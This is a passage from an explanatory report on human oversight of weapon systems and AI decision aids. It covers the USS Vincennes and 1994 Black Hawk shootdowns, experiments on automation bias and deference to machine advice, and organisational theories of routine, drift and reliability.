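| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor announces a possible F-14 |
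| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The air-warfare officer tells headquarters the ship will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Captain Will Rogers holds fire, and the warnings continue |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Within the minute, an operator begins to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24:05 | Under 12 miles, above 12,000 feet and climbing | Rogers turns the firing key |
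| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

The airliner was climbing normally at roughly 380 knots inside its assigned air corridor, about three miles from the centre line. Crew members later remembered an aircraft descending through about 7,800 feet at around 445 knots.

Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft, and its radar did not show the aircraft's size. The operators relied partly on transponder codes, which aircraft send in reply to a radio query. The airliner sent only a Mode III code, which both civilian and military aircraft use. The identification supervisor also saw a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty traced this to how the supervisor had used the equipment. The supervisor had selected the airliner as it took off, but the query stayed aimed at the airport instead of following the aircraft. The reply had probably come from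 a military aircraft on the ground, helped by atmospheric conditions that carried radio signals further than normal.

The crew did look for other explanations. A sailor checked the airline schedule but did not find the flight. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, this was partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones. Another crew member saw the aircraft climbing, jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the report. The ship broadcast repeated warnings on military and civilian distress frequencies, but the airliner's pilot was probably not monitoring the civilian one.

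The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude, which appeared as a number on smaller read-outs at individual consoles. In the last half minute, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, repeatedly reported over the internal circuit that the aircraft was descending, although the coordinator's own read-out showed it climbing. The air-warfare officer also had the correct altitude on a read-out but passed the report to Rogers without checking it, and later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

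Seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. Fogarty calculated that Rogers knew of the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds of them. Crist estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, and the first false report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision. Meanwhile, Rogers was directing a gun battle. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots so that the other could fire had thrown books and equipment across the room.

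### Did the crew see what it expected?

Fogarty asked a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why trained people had reported the opposite of what their screens showed. They suggested "scenario fulfillment". Once convinced that the aircraft was an F-14 on an attack run, the tactical information coordinator may have unconsciously distorted new information to fit that belief. This resembles Sharkey's account of automatic reasoning and would explain why several errors all suggested an attack.

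The explanation is plausible, but nobody could test it because the two specialists arrived after the hearings had ended. Fogarty offered simpler possibilities. The coordinator may have called out only the range, which was falling, and others may have mistaken it for the altitude. Or the coordinator may have read the wrong number from the screen. At least one memory of 7,800 feet was of a real reading, but from the wrong moment. The aircraft passed through that height 33 seconds after the missile hit, while it was falling into the sea.

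A change in the airliner's track number may also have confused the crew. Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474, then adopted the number 4131 from another American ship, the frigate USS Sides. A British warship then used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. An operator who entered the old number would have seen the details of that friendly aircraft. Its recorded speed was 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that the crew remembered and far from the airliner's 380. Fogarty found that the data link had never given two aircraft the same number during the incident, but an operator could still have entered the outdated number.

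The false Mode II reading needs no psychological explanation, since the equipment did display it. Expectation better explains why the crew then kept the F-14 label although the code never reappeared in the system's data. For the altitude, both the psychological and the simpler explanations remain possible.

Some of the errors looked more like unpractised controlled thinking breaking down than like automatic thinking. The officer at another air-warfare console, whom Crist described as inexperienced, pressed the "engage" button four times while the computer was prompting for a choice of weapon.

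The senior officers also disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe thought knowing the correct altitude would probably not have changed the decision, because an attacker could also have been climbing, and the aircraft was flying straight at the ship and ignored every warning. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the system's data, he might not have fired.

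Sides was about 18 miles from Vincennes and tracked the same aircraft. Its captain decided that the aircraft was no threat, reasoning that it would not pass close to his ship, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, it was emitting no radar signals, and earlier flights had been harmless. Two of his crew had already identified it as a regular airline flight. The available information therefore allowed the right conclusion, but unlike Vincennes, Sides was not in a gun battle, and the aircraft was not heading toward it.

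The operators' mistakes can't be neatly separated from the design of Aegis. After a leak in August 1988, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that investigators blamed the operators and not Aegis. Crowe said that Aegis had performed as designed, but he recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Fogarty asked the navy to find a way for the transponder query to follow the selected aircraft. People can misread any display, but these required a busy crew to find and compare small numbers to work out whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which the displays could have shown with a single word.

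### Does combat teach operators to recognise targets?

Some targets give regular cues that a crew can learn to recognise, such as the speed and path of a ballistic missile, which an airliner cannot match. Military and civilian aircraft over the Gulf were much harder to tell apart. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, Iranian military aircraft used every transponder mode and sometimes followed airline routes, while airliners sometimes changed their codes in flight. This is close to varied mapping, since the same cue could come from a target or an airliner. An enemy also has a reason to copy any cue that a crew has learned to regard as harmless.

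Feedback is often even worse. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region challenged aircraft 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners. If a fighter turned away after a warning, the ship's crew could not find out whether its pilot had abandoned an attack or had never planned one. A crew could therefore become more confident over dozens of encounters without getting better at judging intentions.

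Training can supply some of the missing feedback if it uses the right cues. Vincennes had never been in combat before that day, but it had trained against 17 attacking aircraft off the Philippines in May. The crew picked them out from other traffic mainly by using Mode IV, an encrypted signal that identifies friendly military aircraft. Neither an Iranian fighter nor an Iranian airliner would send that signal, so success in the exercise was no evidence that the crew could tell them apart. Fogarty recommended that some of the target drones in live missile exercises fly like airliners, close to simulated attackers.

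Good training in one task may not carry over to another. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise". Accountants who are skilled at checking unpaid bills, for example, may be much worse at detecting fraud. An operator might be excellent at following an aircraft on radar but have little basis for judging what its pilot intends. When an operator sounds certain, the commander should ask how often the operator has made that kind of judgement and then learned whether it was right.

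## How reliable human overseers are in experiments

After a shootdown, investigators can study only one crew on one day, and they rely partly on the crew's memories. Experimenters know in advance which targets are real and which machine alerts are wrong, so they can count how often people catch the machine's mistakes. But their volunteers risk nothing, and most have been civilians.

### The older experiments

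During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators hunting submarines missed contacts late in a watch. To find out, the psychologist Norman Mackworth sat servicemen in front of a blank dial on which a pointer moved one step every second. Twelve times each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps and the man had to press a key. Mackworth reported in 1948 that the men missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three.

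Mackworth largely prevented the decline in detection by telling the men each time whether they had caught or missed a jump. Real operators rarely get this feedback, because when everyone misses a submarine, nobody knows there was a miss to report. Each man in the test also worked alone on a single dull task, so the test's percentages don't apply directly to a weapon crew.

Operators of automated weapons often supervise a machine that does the monitoring for them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine.

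In an experiment published in 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how often people miss events that a computer aid fails to flag and how often they follow its wrong advice. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft, half of them with an aid that monitored the gauges. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid could be wrong. When the aid gave no alert, its users responded to 59 percent of the events, compared with 97 percent among students without an aid. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, its users followed it about 65 percent of the time.

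Airline pilots, who represent professional operators better than students do, made similar errors in a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues. Every pilot who received a false engine-fire warning shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed that it was running normally. About two-thirds later remembered signs of fire that had never appeared.

*The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, reports an experiment from the early 2000s in which a computer advised people on which missile to use. The US Navy was developing a Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight, and expected that a single strike might involve as many as 128 launches. After about 90 minutes of training and a qualifying quiz, 64 engineering students had to choose which missile to send to a newly discovered target. Each student solved one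 problem using only a printed table of missiles, targets and remaining decision times, and another using the table with added symbols that showed how the computer ranked three possible missiles. For half the students, the computer's ranking was wrong because its algorithm could not take into account an intelligence report they had received.

The students decided faster with the ranking but were no more accurate overall. They made significantly more mistakes when the ranking was wrong than when it was right (*p* = 0.024). They took no longer when it was wrong, which suggests that they checked it no more carefully. But each student made only one choice with the computer's help, and those given the wrong ranking also had an extra report to consider, which may have made their problem harder. Cummings and Guerlain nevertheless left recommendations out of the next prototype, in which the computer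 would list the missiles that could reach the target and the operator would choose among them.

### Sensitivity and the readiness to say "target"

An operator who misses a real target may be unable to tell it from a rock, or may have noticed it but wanted more evidence before reporting it. Psychologists separate these causes with signal detection theory, which measures both a person's sensitivity, or how well they can tell targets from everything else, and their criterion, or how much evidence they need before saying "target".

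To measure them, a researcher needs the hit rate, which is the share of real targets that the person calls targets, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of other objects that the person calls targets. Someone who becomes readier to say "target" raises both rates. Someone whose sensitivity improves can get more hits without more false alarms. The usual measure of sensitivity is:

*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)*

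The function *z* converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. It is 0 for 50 percent, about 1.64 for 95 percent and about −0.25 for 40 percent. A person who says "target" equally often for targets and rocks has a *d′* of zero, no matter how many targets they find. Later researchers concluded that part of the decline in tests like Mackworth's came from a change in the criterion, as people learned how rare signals were and became less willing to report one.

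The theory also applies to someone who reviews a computer's proposals. In an illustrative case, software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. An attentive reviewer rejects 60 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the right ones, which leaves 40 errors among 895 approvals. A deferential reviewer also rejects 5 percent of the right ones but only 20 percent of the wrong ones, which leaves 80 errors among 935 approvals. The table adds a strict reviewer, who is as sensitive as the attentive one but needs more evidence to approve.

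| Reviewer | *d′* | Right proposals approved (of 900) | Wrong proposals approved (of 100) | Wrong share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Deferential | 0.8 | 855 | 80 | 8.6% |
| Attentive | 1.9 | 855 | 40 | 4.5% |
| Strict | 1.9 | 720 | 15 | 2.0% |

A commander can turn the attentive reviewer into the strict one by ordering them to approve only clear cases. The unit then attacks 25 fewer wrong targets but also 135 fewer real ones. The deferential reviewer would need better information, more time or a greater willingness to check to match the attentive one, and an order of this kind does not provide those.

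As the software improves, a larger share of the reviewer's rejections are mistakes. If only 10 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong, the attentive reviewer rejects six of them along with about 50 right ones, so nearly nine in ten rejections are mistaken. A reviewer who learns this has good reason to stop rejecting proposals, and would then miss all 10 errors.

If their mistakes were independent, two attentive reviewers would together pass only 16 of the 100 errors. But two people who see the same blurred image and the same computer label will tend to make the same mistakes, so they would probably pass more. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and colleagues published in 2000, two-person crews of students were as likely as people working alone to miss what the automation had missed and to follow its wrong instructions.

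### Random advice about whether to fire

Some volunteers have deferred even more than the deferential reviewer, whose numbers are invented. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran two simulations of drone warfare for *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, one with 135 civilian volunteers in a laboratory and one with 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, volunteers saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, some marked with a symbol for enemies and others with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to say which symbol it had carried.

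A robot, either physically present or on a screen, then agreed or disagreed at random with the volunteers' answers. The volunteers could change their answers before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible and told them that the decision was theirs, and the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
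|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 72% | 65% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Final accuracy when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

When the robot disagreed with them, the online group's final answers were less accurate than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference. A physically present robot had no more influence than a projected one, and people still changed their minds in 65 percent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its answers in a text box.

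The volunteers were less likely to give way to the robot when their first answer had been correct, and less likely to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round. In the laboratory, people who reversed their answer had started with an average confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 among those who kept it. An unsure person can reasonably defer to a more competent adviser. The online volunteers rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, but they had no evidence for these ratings because nobody told them whether any answer was right.

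The experiments are good evidence that unsure people will defer to a machine whose reliability they don't know. They don't show how often a drone crew would defer, because the task tested memory for symbols and, as Holbrook and colleagues point out, does not resemble military procedure. A crew would also know something about its software's record.

The volunteers also became about 16 points more confident when the robot agreed with them, although its agreement carried no information. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports a comparable effect among trainee radiologists who reassessed breast scans with AI. When they changed their confidence but not their reading, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. A commander who hears that a very confident operator agrees with the software may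 therefore be wrong to treat them as two independent opinions.

### Knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people who know more about AI rely on it more sensibly. They recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft with some features hidden.

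In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and the volunteer could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts the first answer about half the time, so if nearly all the changes followed a contradiction, people switched in almost half of the rounds where the advice contradicted them. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index of AI background. With other factors held constant, the predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most.

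They interpret this curve as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. But the curve shows only how often people switched, and switching to correct advice is not a mistake. The differences are also small, and few people were at the top of the scale. Only 25 respondents answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Better evidence for the interpretation comes from volunteers who had done badly during practice. Among them, the share of consequential switches that went from a wrong answer to a right one rose from about 50 to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased.

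### Soldiers and cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the comparison group. The paper's summary statistics give rates of 14 percent for the cadets and 23 percent for the comparison group, while its text gives 6.5 and 11.6 percent.

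The cadets also responded more to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They switched their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when it had been tested extensively and 4.6 percent when testing was unfinished. The civilians' rates were almost identical, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. The civilians followed wrong AI advice 9 percent of the time in the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest that military education may be the reason.

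The cadets' skill is at least as good an explanation. In the practice rounds they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians managed 52 percent, barely better than guessing between two answers. People who can do a task have less reason to take advice about it, and Horowitz and Kahn had already found that civilians with better practice scores switched less. The civilians also took the test three years earlier, in several countries, and did not receive the small amount of course credit that the cadets did. The results are some reason to expect trained officers to defer less than the public, but they do not show that lessons about AI would reduce deference.

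Cadets changed their answers much more when the question had no correct answer. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. The cadets then used a five-point scale to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war. After the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, 49 percent of the robot's group and 48 percent of the human's group changed their answer. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again. Just over half of the 30 returned to their original answer.

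Every cadet received the advice in the same order, and no control group answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers only because the researchers asked again. The experiment is still relevant to judgements of proportionality. If a staff officer or a program first presents only the military advantage, a commander may decide differently from one who sees the expected civilian harm alongside it. Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing values at the same time.

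In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), 36 active-duty US personnel already trained in the task searched sonar images of the seabed for objects resembling real threats. They completed four sessions over about 24 hours without sleep. A session could last three hours, and each set of images contained only five objects of the main target type. In three of the sessions, software circled possible targets, but it missed some and gave some false alarms.

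With the software, participants' detection held steady through the night, but they became worse at telling their correct detections from their mistakes. They also trusted the software less, although its performance had not changed. Because all participants had the software in both night sessions, the experiment can't show whether the software protected them from fatigue. Their poorer judgment of their own detections matters because navies use operators' confidence ratings to decide what to send to inspect or destroy an object, so a tired operator who finds as many mines as a rested one may still mislead the commander about which reports to believe.

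There is more evidence about serving officers' attitudes than about their behaviour, and an officer who is cautious about AI can still follow a wrong recommendation when tired. Kahn and colleagues cite surveys by Lushenko and Sparrow in which military respondents trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding" of how forces should use and oversee it. The cadets had similar attitudes. They were more enthusiastic than the civilians about AI's benefits, but more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the opposite was true of the civilians.

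### Rejecting good advice

People also make the opposite error of ignoring a machine they should believe, which researchers call disuse or algorithm aversion. An operator may let an enemy escape by wrongly rejecting a proposed target, or may kill the people in a vehicle by wrongly rejecting a warning that it is an ambulance.

False alarms are one reason human overseers become less reliable. Smith and colleagues describe experiments by Dixon and Wickens in which people supervising a simulated drone responded more slowly and less accurately to alerts from a system that often gave false ones. They also cite Madhavan and colleagues, who found that people lost trust in an aid that made mistakes on easy targets, even when it was perfect on difficult ones. An operator who sees a program label an obvious tractor as a tank may therefore ignore the program when it later finds a tank that the operator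 would have missed.

People may also discount advice just because a machine gave it. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 master's students in computer science were given recommendations from real reports by the Dutch national cyber security centre. They tended to disagree more with a recommendation when they believed an AI had written it. Expertise in machine learning made no difference, but students who knew more about security agreed more often. The students were civilians who could take their time over each recommendation, so the result does not contradict Holbrook's. People may be more sceptical when they have relevant knowledge and time than when they are trying to remember a symbol they saw for 0.65 seconds.

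Kahn and colleagues cite USS Vincennes as a military example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its output. The official investigation does not support this, because Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type, so the crew had no correct identification to reject.

### What reduces the errors

People check a machine's advice more after seeing it fail in training. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner and two colleagues, 24 engineering students ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Students who had seen the aid fail during training checked significantly more of the evidence behind its later diagnoses. Some of the 24 students still followed a wrong diagnosis, so the researchers concluded that such training reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

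People tend to miss more of an automated system's errors after it has performed well for a long time. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found significantly more errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and about four-fifths when it varied. Without making its software less accurate, a military unit could occasionally insert proposals it knows to be wrong, at a stage when no one can act on them yet. It could then measure how many its reviewers catch and give them the feedback that kept Mackworth's servicemen alert.

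Warning people about automation bias works less well. In the 2000 experiment with student crews, training on the bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, probably because a student who remembers the warning can question an instruction, but nothing prompts the student to check when an alert is missing.

Displays of the machine's uncertainty have helped some professionals. In a 2006 study by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, 30 instructor pilots flew simulated approaches in icing conditions with an aid that was sometimes wrong. Pilots who saw a continuously updated estimate of the aid's confidence had significantly fewer stalls than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. A general label helps less. In the aircraft test, describing the adviser as fully tested nearly doubled the cadets' rate of switching but made no measurable difference to the young civilians. The label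 also gave no indication of accuracy, because the advice was random in both cases. A poorly calibrated confidence display could mislead a crew in the same way.

Experiments on accountability have had mixed results. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer errors of both types when they expected to have to justify their accuracy or overall performance. In the 1998 study of pilots, however, telling pilots that they would have to explain their decisions had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

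Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see a machine's advice. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals, in which Buçinca and colleagues reduced overreliance with such measures. But the volunteers in both of Holbrook's experiments chose an answer before the robot gave its opinion, and most still reversed it when the robot disagreed. The people in the aircraft tests also answered first. None of these experiments included a group that saw the advice first, so judging first may have helped somewhat, but it clearly does not protect people who have little confidence in their first answer.

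A designer can also remove the recommendation and leave the information, as Cummings and Guerlain did. They cite a 2001 study by Sarter and Beth Schroeder in which pilots given correct advice about icing did better than pilots given none, and pilots given wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder therefore preferred displays that show the aircraft's condition to displays that recommend an action, unless the advice is perfectly reliable. But the students choosing Tomahawks were significantly slower without the ranking.

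Switching off an AI's advice may not undo its effects. In the third experiment of *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had classified images with a biased AI kept making its characteristic error after the researchers took the AI away. They did not improve over the remaining trials, and they extended the error to ambiguous cases. An operator who has worked for months with a program that mistakes tractors for tanks may need retraining before taking over from it.

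## Drill, routine and drift in military units

Operators of complex weapons usually work in crews, and much of what a crew does in an engagement follows drills and procedures set long before. A unit can therefore act on habit, as a person can, and its habits can become dangerous without any member intending or noticing it.

### How organisations store decisions

James March and Herbert Simon gave the classic account of routine in *Organizations* (1958). When the alarm sounds in a fire station, the crew carries out a complicated sequence of actions with almost no deliberation. March and Simon called this kind of ready-made response to a particular signal a performance programme. They believed that such programmes account for most behaviour in organisations, and that people look for alternatives only when no existing programme fits.

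Armies write down many of their programmes as standard procedures. A procedure saves time and lets people who have never met rely on one another. If every aircraft switches to a certain radio frequency at a border, a controller knows how to reach any pilot beyond it. This works only if everyone follows the procedure or knows who doesn't.

March and Simon also described "uncertainty absorption", in which someone in an organisation draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. The people who receive it can't tell how doubtful the evidence was. The captain of USS Vincennes, for example, heard that an aircraft was descending but did not see the altitude read-outs that contradicted the report.

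### Why armies drill

US Army manuals define a battle drill as an action that a platoon or smaller group carries out on cue, without deliberating first. British soldiers learn a fixed response to accurate enemy fire. They dash for cover, drop, crawl away from where they dropped, look for the enemy and shoot back. A section that stopped in the open to compare its options would lose people.

The British sociologist Anthony King compares a century of infantry fighting in *The Combat Soldier* (2013). He argues that the mass conscript armies of the world wars gave most of their infantry too little collective training. These armies relied instead on patriotism, ideas of manliness and a few unusually determined soldiers, while many others took cover and contributed little. King thinks professional soldiers now fight together better mainly because they have rehearsed the same drills so often. Other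 researchers, such as Guy Siebold, give more weight to the personal bonds between soldiers.

When a trained team clears a room, the first soldier through the door turns one way, the second turns the other, and each covers a set part of the room. Nobody has to check what the others are doing, which matters because frightened people have little attention to spare. Each soldier knows from the drill where to look, but must still judge whether the person in the corner is a fighter or a hostage.

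Weapon crews can drill loading, switching modes and reporting in fixed phrases until these take almost no thought. Identification is harder to drill because enemy equipment and civilian traffic keep changing. A crew that learns it by rote may respond quickly when it should hesitate. Researchers have criticized the training of Patriot crews on these grounds.

### What makes a unit stop and think

In *Switching Cognitive Gears* (1991), Meryl Louis and Robert Sutton identified three triggers that move people and groups from habit to active thought: a situation they recognise as new, a clear gap between what they expected and what happened, and a request to think. For a radar crew, these might be an unfamiliar signal, a supposed attacker slowing down, or a commander asking what else the contact could be.

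Novelty and surprise prompt a crew to think only if somebody notices them, and a busy crew following its routine may not. On Vincennes, the crew's own consoles showed the discrepancy. A request to think depends less on the crew's alertness, so a unit can write one into its procedures, for instance by requiring crews to report to an officer outside the engagement before they shoot.

Karl Weick and Karlene Roberts looked for a more continuous kind of attention on the flight decks of American aircraft carriers. The captain of the ship they studied led 6,000 people, whose jobs ranged from handling munitions to baking bread, according to Talking About Organizations' *With Special Guest U.S. Navy Rear Admiral Tom Mercer*. Weick and Roberts attributed the crew's reliability to a "collective mind", which they defined as "a pattern of heedful interrelations of actions in a social system", as quoted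 in Psych Safety's *Collective Mind in Organizations*.

People act heedfully when they do their own job with an understanding of how it connects to everyone else's, and adjust it accordingly. For example, a sailor who sets the cables that stop landing aircraft according to each aircraft's weight could copy the weights from a list out of habit. A heedful sailor would also notice if the approaching aircraft was not the next one on the list.

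Carrier crews also let authority move down the ranks. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Roberts reported in 1987 that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck could halt flight operations without asking a superior, and would not be punished if the halt was a mistake. Psych Safety notes that letting the person with the relevant knowledge decide works only where junior people can speak up about what they notice and act on it.

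### Normal accidents or high reliability?

The sociologist Charles Perrow was much less hopeful about what good organisation can achieve. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that if a system is both complex and tightly coupled, small faults will occasionally combine into a major accident, however skilled the operators are. A system is complex, in his sense, when its parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't see at the time. It is tightly coupled when one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to interrupt the chain.

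*Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, describes the dilemma behind this argument. A tightly coupled system needs central authority because a small mishap can spread quickly, but if the system is also complex, decisions need to be made by local people who understand the equipment. Perrow thought that no organisation could fully meet both needs.

Researchers who studied aircraft carriers, submarines and air traffic control replied that some organisations come close. In their theory of high-reliability organisations, people can run hazardous technology safely for long periods if they learn from small failures, defer to expertise, and centralise or delegate authority as the situation requires. Some scholars have proposed this model for managing autonomous weapons.

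The two theories imply different accident patterns for weapon crews. If Perrow is right, an army that links more radars, launchers and programs will occasionally have accidents that nobody foresaw, even among its best crews. An extra alarm may even increase the risk by adding another interaction for the crew to misread. If the other theory is right, crews that report near misses, rehearse surprises and let junior members stop a launch should have far fewer accidents than other crews with identical equipment.

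The evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Perrow's theory gives no accident rate, so a long safe record can't refute it. High-reliability researchers mostly studied organisations already known for safety, and carrier crews get immediate feedback from thousands of launches and landings. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a troubling number of close calls and judged that Perrow's theory explained them better.

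*System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2024) shows that organisation still makes a difference by comparing NASA's space shuttle programme with American air traffic control. Both had strict rules and were short of government money for years, but NASA lost the shuttle Challenger, while air traffic controllers mostly kept their system safe. Among other differences, NASA flew an experimental vehicle on a budget that assumed a launch rate it never achieved, whereas controllers guided standardised aircraft. A new autonomous weapon facing an enemy who adapts is more like the shuttle than like a standardised aircraft.

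*Machine Failing* argues that both theories start too late, after the armed forces have put the software into service. Even a heedful crew can have a display that hides information the crew needs, because designers and contractors fixed the layout years earlier without asking operators.

Commanders can also reduce the coupling. The Mitchell Institute's *Distributed Judgment* (2026) applies Perrow's ideas to American air command and recommends keeping information tightly coupled and decisions loosely coupled, except where the risk requires otherwise. Several air defence batteries could then share a radar picture, but one battery's decision to fire would not commit the others to firing. A false label in the shared picture would still reach all of them.

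### Two Black Hawks over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, in clear weather, two F-15 pilots mistook US Army Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing 26 people. An AWACS radar aircraft was controlling both the fighters and the helicopters, and an officer on board had the authority to stop the attack.

The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone that protected Iraq's Kurds. Coalition crews had flown more than 50,000 hours there in over 1,000 days without a major accident. Eflein's *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations* quotes the US Air Force secretary, Sheila Widnall, who wrote in 1993 that such peacekeeping missions needed no special training programmes because "pre-mission briefings are sufficient".

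That morning the helicopters entered the zone, reported to the AWACS and landed at Zakhu, a town just inside it. They then left for Irbil, much deeper in the zone, carrying coalition officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser. Their pilots gave the destination as a code word. The AWACS controller handling them didn't know which city it meant and didn't look it up. The helicopters were soon flying among mountains and faded from the radar, and the symbol identifying them as helicopters disappeared from the crew's screens.

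The F-15s arrived about an hour after the helicopters first entered the zone. The pilots detected a slow, low-flying contact, and the AWACS controller told them he had no radar contact there. The lead pilot queried the contact's secure identification signal. The display showed a friendly reply for about a second, and then none for the next four or five. When the pilot reported the contact again, the controller confirmed a radar return at that spot but didn't mention that it might be friendly.

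GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by US congressional investigators, found that friendly signals began reaching the AWACS about seven minutes before the shootdown and were continuous for two of those minutes. In the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screens for the crew to tell them apart.

Each pilot made one pass to look at the helicopters. The lead pilot saw them for three or four seconds and took them for Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq flew. The wingman saw them for two or three seconds, from further away. When the lead pilot asked him to confirm the identification, the wingman answered "tally two". He later testified that he meant only that he could see two helicopters, but the lead pilot took it as agreement. Each pilot then fired one missile.

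The F-15 pilots had no need to hurry. The officer directing the mission from the ground told GAO that they could have returned to Turkish airspace, refuelled and come back before the helicopters could leave the zone. The task force commander suspected that rivalry with F-16 pilots played a part. F-16 pilots had scored the operation's only previous fighter kill, and two F-16s were due to arrive 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s.

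### Why nobody stepped in

The airborne command element, an officer who represented the air commander aboard the AWACS, had the authority to stop the attack. Standing orders required pilots to report any interception of an unidentified aircraft to him. The F-15 pilots did not do so, but he overheard them. He later testified that he was considering whether the Iraqis had set a trap and that he had no idea the pilots would fire so soon.

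The AWACS also carried two experienced people to help the new crew on its first flight over the zone. One was taking a break in the galley, and the other had fallen asleep in the rest area. The controllers had never worked together as a team. They had done one simulator session instead of two, with old maps and no Black Hawks on the list of friendly aircraft.

The best-known study of the shootdown is *Friendly Fire* by Scott Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour who had himself been a victim of friendly fire. Snook draws on research about bystanders to explain the silence aboard the AWACS. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, volunteers heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four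 others were listening.

Snook uses the term "fallacy of social redundancy" for the belief that more watchers mean more safety. Several people on the AWACS had part of the information, and each could assume that the problem was somebody else's. Their formal duties encouraged this assumption. The surveillance staff said they were responsible only for aircraft south of the zone. The other controllers said that surveillance had to identify unknown aircraft everywhere, and Air Force regulations supported the controllers.

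### Practical drift, stage by stage

Snook's wider explanation is practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". It has four stages, which differ in whether people follow the rules or the demands of their local task, and in how closely units depend on one another.

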